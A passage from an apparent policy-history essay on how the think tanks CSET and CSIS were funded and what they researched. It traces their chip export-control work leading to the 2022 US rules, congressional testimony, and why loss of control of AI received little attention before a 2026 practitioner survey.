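Open Philanthropy is the only donor above $10 million on CSET's current list. Donors of between $1 million and $10 million include Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Microsoft and the defense contractor Leidos each gave less than $200,000. Danzig and the chip designer Nvidia each gave less than $15,000.

The other donors who explained their support mostly wanted the same things as Open Philanthropy. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a $275,000 grant from October 2024 for work on jobs, military uses, cybersecurity, biotechnology, and competition and cooperation between countries. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a recommendation to donors, praises CSET for influencing policy and training future policymakers. As evidence, it cites the Defense Department's principles for using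 AI, whose supporting documents list two CSET staff as consultants. One of the principles is that AI should be reliable, safe and secure.

The founding grant was supposed to work this way, with advisers present when officials wrote the rules. But Founders Pledge acknowledged that it had found no in-depth analysis of CSET's role in the principles or of how much good they did. Founders Pledge also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's judgment, so its assessment isn't independent.

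The CSIS program began with much less money than CSET. Romesh Wadhwani's $5 million equaled about four months of Open Philanthropy's average giving to CSET. CSIS said in *Launch Event* (2023) that the new center would help officials understand new technologies and their effects on national security. That purpose could include work on loss of control but doesn't call for it.

Speakers at CSIS's *Launch Conference* came from organizations including Google, the consulting firm Accenture, the CIA and the Defense Department. One panel covered governance and another covered warfare. Any new AI center in Washington might have invited similar people, so the list is only weak evidence of what the donor wanted.

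CSIS takes no policy positions as an institution, so a donor can't buy its official support for a policy. A donor can still decide which programs exist, as Wadhwani did when he paid for one on AI. He had no known interest in AI catastrophe, yet the program he funded ended up with much the same reputation as CSET. This makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy's strategy led CSET to focus on China.

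### The Politico investigation

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that, in Politico's words, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Three senators leading Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

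The critics in the article charged that the network was turning Washington's attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Their other main charge was about money. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that if the government required companies to get licenses for advanced AI, the few leading firms would benefit.

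Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would cost the leading companies most. He also said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that many grantees didn't share the funder's concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked on CSET's talent research, said that his program had no policy agenda and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though applicants didn't need to hold any particular worldview.

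Baker replied on CSET's behalf that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers had emphasized AI's real-world harms as well as long-term risks.

CSET's publications up to then support her position more than the critics'. CSET's grants were by far the largest that Politico listed, but well under a tenth of its early papers seem to have been about AI safety of any kind. If Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to fill Washington with warnings about an AI apocalypse, the grants produced very few of them. Politico had a stronger case about 2023 itself, when Murdick testified in the Senate about AI's long-term risks.

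Within days of the story, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a *Fortune* newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but she left out the replies. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about AI staff on loan from outside organizations. He said there were reasonable concerns that they were shaping policy to benefit their funders, and he named Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

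This attention could have made work on loss of control riskier for CSET. After October 2023, critics of a CSET paper on the subject could call it the donor's message more easily than they could a paper on Chinese military contracts. Baker's reply suggests that CSET already felt some need to show it wasn't preoccupied with long-term risks. Berger and Oehlsen also wrote that many AI safety efforts faced new, well-financed opposition.

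But the evidence is only circumstantial. It shows that CSET had a motive to be careful, but not that CSET dropped or toned down any paper. The investigation also came too late to affect anything CSET published from 2019 to 2022.

Research on China drew this kind of criticism too. In its 2026 article, the Washington Examiner was suspicious of the limits on chip exports to China because Ben Buchanan had helped design them while on loan from CSET to the White House, and because Anthropic later supported them. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper noted that his ties to CSET didn't mean the center's donors had told him what to do.

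When CSIS set up its program, it didn't name Open Philanthropy among the funders, so the program's staff could write about loss of control without anyone tracing their papers back to Moskovitz. If the scrutiny held CSET back after 2023, CSIS should have taken up the subject more readily than CSET did.

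## How chip research became export controls

In November 2018, two months before CSET opened, the Commerce Department asked the public how it should control exports of emerging technologies. Export controls forbid companies to sell listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require them to get a license first. CSET was free to choose its subjects, and export controls were one of the first it took up.

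### The letter of January 2019

Matheny sent CSET's reply, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), on January 10, in the month the center opened. He went through what a country needs to build AI and judged whether the United States could usefully withhold each item.

He thought software was a poor target for export controls. People can copy or steal it easily. "AI" is also hard to define in law, so careful researchers would share less than the rules allowed while others exploited the vagueness. Controls would also make American laboratories less attractive to foreign talent.

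Matheny called AI chips "not currently desirable" as a target for export controls. The US government had stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the TaihuLight, and Chinese engineers had used Chinese-designed processors. Less than a year and a half later, the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. By his account, the ban cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars, and Chinese chip firms gained hundreds of millions along with technical experience.

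He did recommend controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines that make chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94 percent of this equipment. One set of the newest lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon with light, cost $120 million and was too big and fragile to steal unnoticed.

CSET reached its main conclusion before it had published any research on chips. It could do so because the basic figures were public. Matheny took the market shares from a 2016 report by a US trade agency.

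The timing also weakens CSET's claim to have written about chips ahead of demand. Its paper on why AI chips matter came out in April 2020, 17 months after the Commerce Department asked about export controls.

In his letter, Matheny described the danger as democracies losing their lead in AI. He also supported narrow controls on software for surveillance and censorship. He didn't mention accidents or loss of control, although Open Philanthropy had praised his attention to the risks of new technology. The omission is understandable, since the department had asked about exports.

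### Light bulbs and lithography machines

Helen Toner explained CSET's reasoning in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. She said that before a government blocks an export, it should ask what the buyer will do instead. A country that can't buy American light bulbs will buy them from someone else, so a ban mostly hurts the American seller.

Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to mass-produce the most advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. If the Dutch government blocks a sale, the buyer has no other manufacturer to buy from. Each machine is so large that flying one to Taiwan takes several jumbo jets.

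This makes the machine a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that a buyer who is refused can't soon replace it. The buyer may eventually learn to make it, however. Matheny had this worry about chips, and it is why CSET thought the order of the controls was important.

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) argued that broad controls on chips would backfire unless strong controls on chipmaking machines were already in place. If the United States withholds chips but sells the machines, China has a reason to build its own chip factories and can buy the equipment for them. Flynn noted that the processors in China's TaihuLight supercomputer may have been made on imported equipment. If the United States and its allies withhold the machines first, China has to keep buying their chips. These countries can then sell chips to Chinese companies in general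 but refuse the army or the surveillance agencies.

Flynn's description of AI gave little reason to worry about loss of control. He compared general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop and wrote that each tool made there could "only serve a single, narrow purpose". A narrow tool can break, but it is hard to imagine one evading the control of the people who run it. His description fit most AI in February 2020, but it was out of date within a year or so, when CSET's own researchers were testing GPT-3 on a range of writing tasks.

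### Counting the suppliers

CSET's next papers added numbers. *AI Chips*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, explained that a country couldn't make do with older chips because running the same AI application on them could cost tens to thousands of times more.

That same month, the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020). The paper shows how few companies can make the most advanced chips. In 2019, 94 chipmakers could make chips with transistors of 180 nanometers or smaller, or were planning to. Only three could make 5-nanometer chips or were planning to. China produced about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment.

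Khan and Flynn then estimated what would happen if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withheld the equipment for making chips of 45 nanometers and below. China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent. When they gave more weight to more advanced chips, its share would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. The estimate assumed that China's existing machines would wear out and that China couldn't replace them.

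Khan and Flynn also argued that the equipment makers, who stood to lose Chinese customers, would find buyers elsewhere. The world's demand for chips doesn't depend on where the factories are, they argued, so factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would expand to meet it and buy the machines. They accepted that the equipment makers might lose money in the near term.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) laid out a decision tree for officials. They should first try to slow the construction of Chinese chip factories. If that failed, they could try to slow Chinese chip design. Once China depended on imported chips, they could stop particular users from getting them. For each step, Khan listed the items to control and the countries whose help officials would need. A companion report, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), examined each part of the supply chain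 to show where the allies had the most leverage.

The United States already required licenses for much chipmaking equipment before CSET wrote about it, and in 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's license to ship EUV machines to China. But Khan found that American licensing officers typically approved applications, so the existing rules had little effect. He wanted officials to apply a presumption of denial. He also wanted all the producing countries to act together or not at all, because broad controls by the United States alone could cause its own chip industry to decline.

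Khan supported the controls mostly because of what the Chinese government might do with advanced technology, such as start arms races or improve its surveillance. He also wrote that allied control of chip production would help ensure that people developed these technologies "safely and ethically". Open Philanthropy, the funder, had also worried about arms races in 2019, so the chip research had some connection to its concerns. But Khan was worried about a rival government using AI that worked as intended, and loss of control is a danger even when a government has good intentions.

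### The rules of October 7, 2022

The Biden administration's controls became public in two stages, the first in early September 2022, when Nvidia and AMD disclosed that they could no longer sell their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that Chinese buyers would now spend their money on chips from Chinese designers, who would use it to catch up. Matheny had made much the same argument in 2019.

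In his October 2022 report for CSIS, Gregory Allen agreed that this reasoning was sound, but said that it applied only to an incomplete policy. The full rules of October 7 covered four layers of the supply chain, and each layer closed off a way around the one before:

1. Chinese buyers could no longer get high-end AI chips. Formally, sellers needed a license, but officials told them to expect a refusal.
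2. Chinese firms might respond by designing their own chips. Three companies with most of their staff in the United States dominate the software for this, and the rules stopped Chinese firms from using it for high-end AI chips. To deal with pirated copies, the rules also barred factories anywhere in the world from making such chips for them.
3. China might then make the chips at home. The rules blocked American equipment for making processors at 16 nanometers or below, with similar limits for memory chips.
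4. Finally, China might try to build the equipment itself, so the rules blocked American components for it.

The foreign direct product rule let the United States give orders to factories abroad by claiming authority over goods made there with American software or machines. Allen wrote that every advanced chip factory depends on American machines. He described the result as "strangling with an intent to kill".

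The ban on chips applied to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centers there. Allen defended the broad ban by pointing to the earlier ban on Intel's Xeon processors, which had covered only military supercomputer centers. Those centers still got the chips through shell companies. Matheny, however, took the Intel case as a warning against controlling chips.

The table below compares the rules, as Allen described them, with CSET's advice.

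| Item | CSET's advice by January 2021 | Rules of October 7, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presume denial | Presumed denial for advanced equipment |
| AI chips | Keep selling for civilian use, but refuse military and surveillance users | Presumed denial for all buyers in China |
| Software for chip designers | A backup if controls on equipment fail | Blocked for high-end AI chips |
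| Allies | Act together or not at all | The United States consulted them but acted alone |

The controls on equipment look a lot like CSET's plan. Khan had compared four possible cutoffs, including 16 nanometers, which he expected to work well in the medium or long term and to cost equipment makers little. The ban on chips went well beyond what he had recommended. It didn't entirely contradict Flynn, though, because Flynn had objected to controlling chips without controlling equipment, and the administration controlled both at once.

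In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner still distinguished controls on chipmaking equipment from controls on chips. She said that CSET's research had focused on equipment, where she thought the case for controls was straightforward, and that controls on chips involved more tradeoffs. She also thought officials had enforced the equipment controls poorly while people argued about chips.

### Who shaped the rules and who explained them

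The best evidence that CSET shaped the rules is that several of its people were in the White House when officials wrote them. Ben Buchanan helped design the controls while on loan from CSET. Khan had joined the National Security Council staff in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated the council's work on technology, had co-written a February 2020 CSET paper on working with allies on AI.

This is good evidence that the argument reached the people who made the decision. It doesn't show who wrote which part, or whether the administration would have done much the same without CSET. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, also recommended export controls to protect American and allied advantages in chipmaking equipment, in a passage quoted by the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady. But Matheny sat on that commission, so the two recommendations weren't fully independent.

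CSIS, by contrast, published Allen's report after the rules came out, so the report can't have influenced them. He might have advised officials privately before October, but his report reads like the work of an outsider. He was surprised, for example, that the administration hadn't blacklisted Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips.

Allen explained the rules, which was useful because they were hard to follow and the September disclosure had given people the wrong idea. Others explained them too, including Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who discussed them publicly on October 27 at CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Still, a year later, The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, called Allen one of Washington's most influential analysts of the chip controls.

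### Gaps and revisions

Allen's report may have had more effect on the later revisions. It ended with a list of gaps for the administration to close, and some items match what the government did next.

He wrote that the United States needed its allies to join the controls, and by late 2023 it had a deal with Japan and the Netherlands. But he had also predicted that the White House would make recruiting allies a priority, so it presumably didn't need his suggestion. Khan had also asked for allies to join in 2021.

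Allen also warned that the rules didn't cover Chinese-owned companies outside China, which could buy extra chips for their foreign data centers and smuggle them into China. The second Trump administration restricted such companies' access to advanced chips, according to *Demystifying America's Chips War With China*, a Daily Caller News Foundation opinion column. The column doesn't connect the decision to CSIS.

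Allen's list omitted the most urgent gap. The 2022 rules covered only chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very quickly. In his report, Allen had explained the second condition as a way to exempt chips for products like game consoles. Nvidia soon designed chips for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at speeds below the limit. Allen told The Wire China in late 2023 that the slower data exchange didn't seem to have hurt Chinese AI developers very much.

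On October 17, 2023, the government revised the rules, dropping the limit on data exchange and judging chips by their processing power. It added a second measure, processing power per square millimeter of silicon, to stop buyers from getting around the rules by combining many small chips. The new rules also effectively blocked Dutch sales of an older kind of lithography machine that Chinese factories were using to make fairly advanced chips. *All In*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, called the new package more ambitious than the original.

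By then Allen had become more critical. The 2022 rules were based on the assumption that Chinese factories would have to slow down or close without American spare parts. But in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which had kept its factory running and improved its technology. Allen said a government could sensibly sell China almost everything or almost nothing. The worst policy, he said, was to threaten to hold China back while still selling it the tools to become independent, and he thought the controls had often done that in practice.

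CSIS also published evidence against one of the early arguments for restraint, CSET's warning that controls on chips would push China to build its own industry. According to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, China had already decided to do so in April 2018, when the United States imposed severe controls on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Allen told The Wire China that by 2019 one Chinese memory chip company had 800 people working full time to remove American products from its supply chain.

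CSIS kept writing about the controls for years. *Where the Chips Fall* is a guide to the revisions from 2022 to 2024, and *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which is more skeptical, argues that restrictions alone aren't enough. In 2025 CSIS published reports on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and on controls by US allies, and Allen testified before the Senate that December. The controls gave analysts steady work because Chinese buyers and American sellers adapted to every revision, and officials then needed to know what had gone wrong. Loss of control didn't create similar work because there were no rules on it to revise.

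### The shifting aims

As the rules got stricter, officials also changed the purpose they gave for them. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes the October 2022 controls as an attempt to limit China's supercomputers, its ability to make advanced chips and its access to chips with possible military uses. Toner recalled that the early messaging was about the Chinese military and human rights abuses.

Toner thought drones and police face recognition were poor reasons for the rules, because a drone carries a small chip rather than the large kind found in data centers, and a police force can run face recognition without a huge cluster. Officials later said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI systems. Toner found this the most sensible of the stated reasons, because such systems need large numbers of the best chips.

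Officials may have had that aim from the beginning. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, Chhabra said that language model development had been "a big focus" in 2022. But at the time, people most easily understood that the chips went into computers for modeling nuclear weapons. He said this was true, but that too few chips were involved for export controls to make much difference.

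Chhabra was speaking three years later as head of national security policy at Anthropic, which supports the controls, so he may have remembered the government as more farsighted than it was. But Allen had reached a similar view at the time, concluding in his October 2022 report for CSIS that the administration believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI". He noted that the administration planned to keep the limits on chips fixed while the rest of the world moved ahead, so China would fall further behind each year. That makes more sense as a plan for the future of AI than as a way to stop weapons research already under way.

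After the 2023 revision, Allen was less sure. He told The Wire China that the first rules might have been a poor fit for the original aim, or that officials might have decided because of ChatGPT that they had less time than they had thought. Chhabra's account supports the first explanation, but both could be true.

Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, described a broader aim in *'An Act of War'* (Palmer 2023). She said the United States had picked technologies in which "China should not advance", and that future economic growth would depend on those technologies.

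The second Trump administration changed the aim again. According to Toner, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that winning against China meant having more market share in chips. Each advanced chip sold to China, a failure under the earlier aims, now counted as a success. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations, and that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise.

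Toner attributed the confusion to the fact that hurting China was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on. They could support the controls without agreeing on what the controls were for. This also made it easier to interest officials in research on chips than in research on loss of control. An official who cared only about the Chinese navy and one who expected superhuman AI within a decade could both use Khan's paper.

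None of these accounts lists loss of control as a reason for the export rules. CSIS, Toner and Chhabra all describe what China might do with the chips, or what American companies might earn from them. The rules are long and may mention loss of control in passing, but an important reason would probably have come up in at least one of the accounts.

Preventing loss of control would have been an odd reason to give for the export controls, because they limited who could build advanced AI but didn't require anyone, in China or the United States, to keep an AI system under control. Someone could support the controls in the hope that a larger American lead would leave more time for safety work, but none of these accounts attributes that argument to an official.

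### What loss of control lacked

The chip researchers started with a concrete question from a government department about what to restrict, and CSET could reply with a list of machines. Before 2023, the closest equivalent on the safety side was probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft framework on AI risk, on which CSET also commented. But the framework covered AI risks in general, and companies could choose whether to follow it. A paper about systems escaping human control wouldn't have given an official a specific measure to approve.

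The supply chain was also easy to measure. In another reply to the Commerce Department, CSET included a table that lists the Netherlands as having 100 percent of the market for EUV machines. Readers could check that figure by looking for a second supplier. A claim that a future AI system might deceive its operators was much harder to check in 2021.

But one proposal in the chip papers relied on a measurement that would also have been useful for studying loss of control. Khan's last option was to restrict large purchases of cloud computing, so that Chinese users couldn't rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. Such a rule depends on measuring how much computing power a customer uses. The same measurement could have identified the American companies training the largest models, which a government worried about losing control of AI would have wanted to start with. Khan was writing about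 China and didn't suggest this.

The Commerce Department already had a list of controlled goods and a staff that issued licenses, so the Biden administration could impose the October 2022 rules without waiting for Congress to pass a law. No American agency licensed the training of AI models, so a researcher who wanted such licensing would have had to ask Congress to create a new power. Open Philanthropy had worried that CSET would encourage this kind of early regulation.

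This was less of an obstacle for research on what AI systems should have access to, because banks and power companies already had regulators who could have set limits. CSET could have used the same methods it used for chips and listed the most important systems and the agencies with authority over them. But no regulator seems to have asked for such a paper.

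## What government asked for

CSET is funded by grants and doesn't sell research to agencies, so there are no contracts showing what officials wanted from it. Officials made their wishes known by inviting its analysts to testify before committees, requesting briefings, borrowing researchers, and quoting its papers. CSET and its donors treat this attention as a measure of success.

Officials can influence what a center studies without telling its analysts what to write, even when its donors let it choose its topics. If officials use a paper on chips and ignore one on AI accidents, only the chip paper helps the center renew its funding.

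In an autumn 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner said CSET's staff look for the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. She described "a steady demand" from subject specialists inside the government, who care about details whatever the headlines are. For example, when the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET asked officials how they would carry out the controls and whether they had the information they needed.

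Government specialists need facts to run their programs. Before 2023, probably very few federal officials had a job that involved loss of control of AI, so this steady demand for facts would have produced few papers about it.

Anyone can answer an agency's request for comment. CSET answered the Commerce Department on export controls and the National Institute of Standards and Technology on its AI risk framework. So CSET replied when an agency asked about safety, as would be expected if government demand shaped what it wrote.

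### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

The closest CSET came to selling the government anything was lending it a staff member on secondment. Jason Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and while there he brought in Ben Buchanan, who was running CSET's CyberAI project, to help write the administration's AI policies.

Buchanan worked in government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for hard-to-fill jobs. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, whereas Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon fellows.

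Buchanan had tested a frontier model before he joined the White House, as a co-author of CSET's 2021 study of whether GPT-3 could produce disinformation. But he became known for his part in restricting chip exports. Other CSET researchers could see from his career that expertise in chip controls led to influence more than expertise in testing models did.

Buchanan's hiring is weaker evidence of what the government wanted independently of CSET, because Matheny, the official who hired him, was CSET's founding director. Matheny already knew Buchanan's work and presumably shared many of his views. Without Matheny, the White House might have hired someone else or no one.

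### The subjects of hearings

Congressional hearings are better documented. The table lists nine selected appearances by staff of the two centers.

| Date | Body | Witness | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | House Budget Committee | Jason Matheny, CSET | AI and the US economy |
| 2021 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Anna Puglisi, CSET | "Beijing's Long Arm: Threats to U.S. National Security" |
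| About 2021 | House Intelligence Committee | Will Hunt, CSET | The US semiconductor industry |
| May 2022 | Two House Science subcommittees | Andrew Lohn, CSET | Security of open-source software |
| 2023 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Gregory Allen, CSIS | "China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies" |
| September 19, 2023 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Allen, and Dewey Murdick of CSET | "Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security" |
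| October 19, 2023 | House Judiciary subcommittee | William Hannas, CSET | Intellectual property |
| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Helen Toner, CSET | "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" |
| 2025 | House Judiciary subcommittee | Toner | Security and transparency of frontier AI |

None of the four appearances before 2023 was about AI systems going wrong by themselves. Puglisi discussed how China collects genetic data, according to CSET, and Hunt recommended ways to strengthen the chip industry.

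The committee had asked about the economy, and Matheny's opening statement, CSET's *Preparing the U.S. Economy for an AI Future Through Wise Policy Choices*, answered that question. Its four points covered the benefits of AI, why the United States led in it, the government's role in supporting companies, and access to advanced chips. Matheny mentioned safety once, in a list of research that companies were likely to neglect, and asked Congress to fund a national facility for testing AI systems.

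Lohn came a little closer to addressing loss of control. He warned that developers who share AI code publicly can also spread its weaknesses. According to CSET, his recommendations included that the government draw up a prioritized list of AI systems and resources. Officials would need a similar list to decide which systems to keep under the tightest control, but Lohn wanted his as a defense against hackers.

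Allen's 2023 testimony to the US-China commission, which advises Congress, shows that witnesses had some freedom to go beyond a hearing's stated topic. The hearing's full title mentioned export controls and investment screening, but Allen gave one section of his statement, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, to AI accidents. He described a scenario in which a Chinese early-warning system wrongly reports an American surprise attack and China retaliates. While he was at the Pentagon, his department had twice tried to discuss such risks with the Chinese military. In 2021 he gave the presentation himself, and the Chinese side refused to discuss it.

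Invitations set the main subject of testimony, but witnesses could raise other subjects. Allen brought up accidents at a hearing on export controls, so other witnesses could have brought up loss of control.

Hearings are also an imperfect record of demand, because organizers look for witnesses who have already written about the subject. In 2021, a Senate staffer who wanted a witness on Chinese data collection would have found Puglisi easily, but one who wanted a witness on AI escaping human control would have had little reason to think of CSET. The table partly shows what the centers were known for, and it would look much the same if Congress had been following the centers' interests rather than the centers following Congress's.

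### The national security commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence has the same problem. The Senate Intelligence Committee appointed Matheny to it in 2018, before CSET opened, and he remained a member while he ran the center.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021. The two halves were titled "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The commission recommended that the United States stay two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. On safety, one chapter described how the government could become justifiably confident in its AI systems, mostly through testing and better engineering. The commission also recommended that the United States affirm that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from China and Russia.

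The report's mix of subjects is close to that of CSET's early publications, which had a great deal on competition and less on reliability. A researcher who took the report as a guide to what Washington wanted would have concluded that CSET already had the balance about right. But Matheny helped write the report, so nobody can say how much of its balance came from officials and how much from him.

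### Creating demand

Demand for an organization like CSET was not obvious when its founders proposed it. Toner told ChinaTalk that people responded to the idea of a whole organization for emerging technology and national security by asking, "A whole organization? Like, four people?" The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said he had spent years trying and failing to persuade funders that competition with China mattered. In his view, CSET exists only because those funders trusted Matheny.

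Matheny had told Georgetown in 2019 that demand for AI analysis had far outgrown the supply. The two accounts are compatible if officials wanted help with AI in general but hadn't thought of asking for a center like CSET. The Commerce Department's November 2018 request suggests that at least some officials wanted help.

CSET then gave officials work they hadn't known they could get, and they presumably began to expect it. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSIS now does more translation and data visualization, which had been core parts of CSET's model.

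CSET could have tried to do the same for loss of control, but that would probably have been harder. A paper on Chinese chips had readers in both parties because of hostility to China, which Toner described to 80,000 Hours as a rare point of agreement. Most readers of a paper on AI escaping human control would have needed convincing that the problem existed before they could be offered a solution.

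Analysts could write about whatever they liked, but officials rewarded some subjects much sooner than others. This more modest version of the explanation based on demand fits the early years better than the original.

### When senators did ask

By 2023, some senators were asking about the larger risks. At the Homeland Security hearing on September 19, Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the subcommittee, said that Congress had paid less attention to "so-called catastrophic risks". She wanted AI that criminals couldn't easily abuse and that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways". She said Congress should eventually require all AI hardware to run only fundamentally safe systems. Her Republican colleague Mitt Romney said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He discussed proposals for an international agreement, a new federal agency, tests before release and tracking of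 powerful chips.

The three witnesses came from CSIS, CSET and the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that does much of its work for the government. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Allen used his opening statement to argue that dangerous technology was becoming cheap. He gave three examples:

- The Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month of 2016, with drones that typically cost $650.
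- Terrorists might use gene editing to make a virus both deadly and contagious.
- Amateurs could make convincing fake videos on a laptop.

All three are forms of misuse. RAND's Jeff Alstott also discussed biological weapons, but he began by saying that the sciences of explaining how AI behaves and testing it for dangerous capabilities were "still in their infancy", and that models already on the market behaved in ways their makers hadn't anticipated.

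Allen can fairly say that he answered the question, because Hassan's own example of a catastrophic risk was AI helping terrorists develop weapons. But she had also raised AI that behaves unexpectedly, and only Alstott addressed that in his opening statement. Politico's report that Murdick testified in the Senate in 2023 about long-term risks very probably refers to this hearing too.

The same senators had called all three men to the same hearing, so demand can't explain why Allen and Alstott began so differently. Their own knowledge and judgment, or the interests of their institutes, are likelier reasons. Senator Schumer had launched his AI framework at CSIS in June. Three months later, with senators asking about catastrophe, the head of CSIS's AI program talked about drones, viruses and fake videos in his opening statement. One statement is a small sample, but it counts against the explanation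 based on demand.

A year later, interest had grown. An announcement distributed by Public (2024) described "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" as the sixth hearing on AI that one Senate Judiciary subcommittee had held in that Congress. In her written testimony, Toner (2024) focused on topics where discussion inside leading AI companies differed from discussion outside them.

*Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) lists a former Google researcher and a former OpenAI employee among the other witnesses. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board and voted to remove its chief executive in 2023. Given the hearing's title, the senators probably invited her more for that experience than for anything CSET had published. So even this invitation is weak evidence of whether Congress wanted frontier AI research from CSET as an institution.

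### The reversal of 2025

The White House changed course in January 2025. President Trump's executive orders prioritized removing barriers to AI adoption. A year later, the Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the centers had been following the executive branch's priorities, they would probably have stopped writing about frontier safety around this time.

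CSET, by contrast, moved toward more work on frontier AI in 2025, and demand from the White House can't have been the reason. It held its workshop on automated AI R&D in July. That autumn Toner, who was running the center, told ChinaTalk that she was hiring someone to work on frontier AI and hoped to do more on it, though by her account most of the staff didn't expect AGI soon.

Research centers could still find an audience for work on frontier AI outside the White House. The House Judiciary subcommittee that heard Hannas in 2023 had since added artificial intelligence to its name, and it invited Toner to give recommendations on the security and transparency of American frontier AI. Toner also pointed to California, where a bitter fight over an AI safety bill in 2024 was followed by an expert report and a less controversial law in 2025. European officials completed their code of practice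 for AI companies after the code had looked close to collapse.

CSIS's best-known work stayed on chips and China when senators became worried about catastrophe from AI, and again when the White House lost interest in it. Neither CSIS nor CSET followed the White House closely in choosing topics in these years, although government demand may still have affected individual papers.

### What officials believed in 2026

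The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) tried to find out what people in national security thought in private, as opposed to what members of Congress wanted to discuss in public hearings. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), it surveyed 111 practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

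The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It also organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered each person $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. About 85 percent of the respondents worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, so they don't represent the average official.

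When asked for the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as for biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. The option closest to loss of control, people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, tied for third with 39 percent. Allen's 2023 testimony would have fit this group's concerns well.

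But the median respondent in the same group gave a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), incorrectly reported that 33 percent of respondents expected loss of control.

The most quoted figure from the survey is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. It combines answers to two questions IST asked: how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and the highest risk respondents would tolerate to gain "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership".

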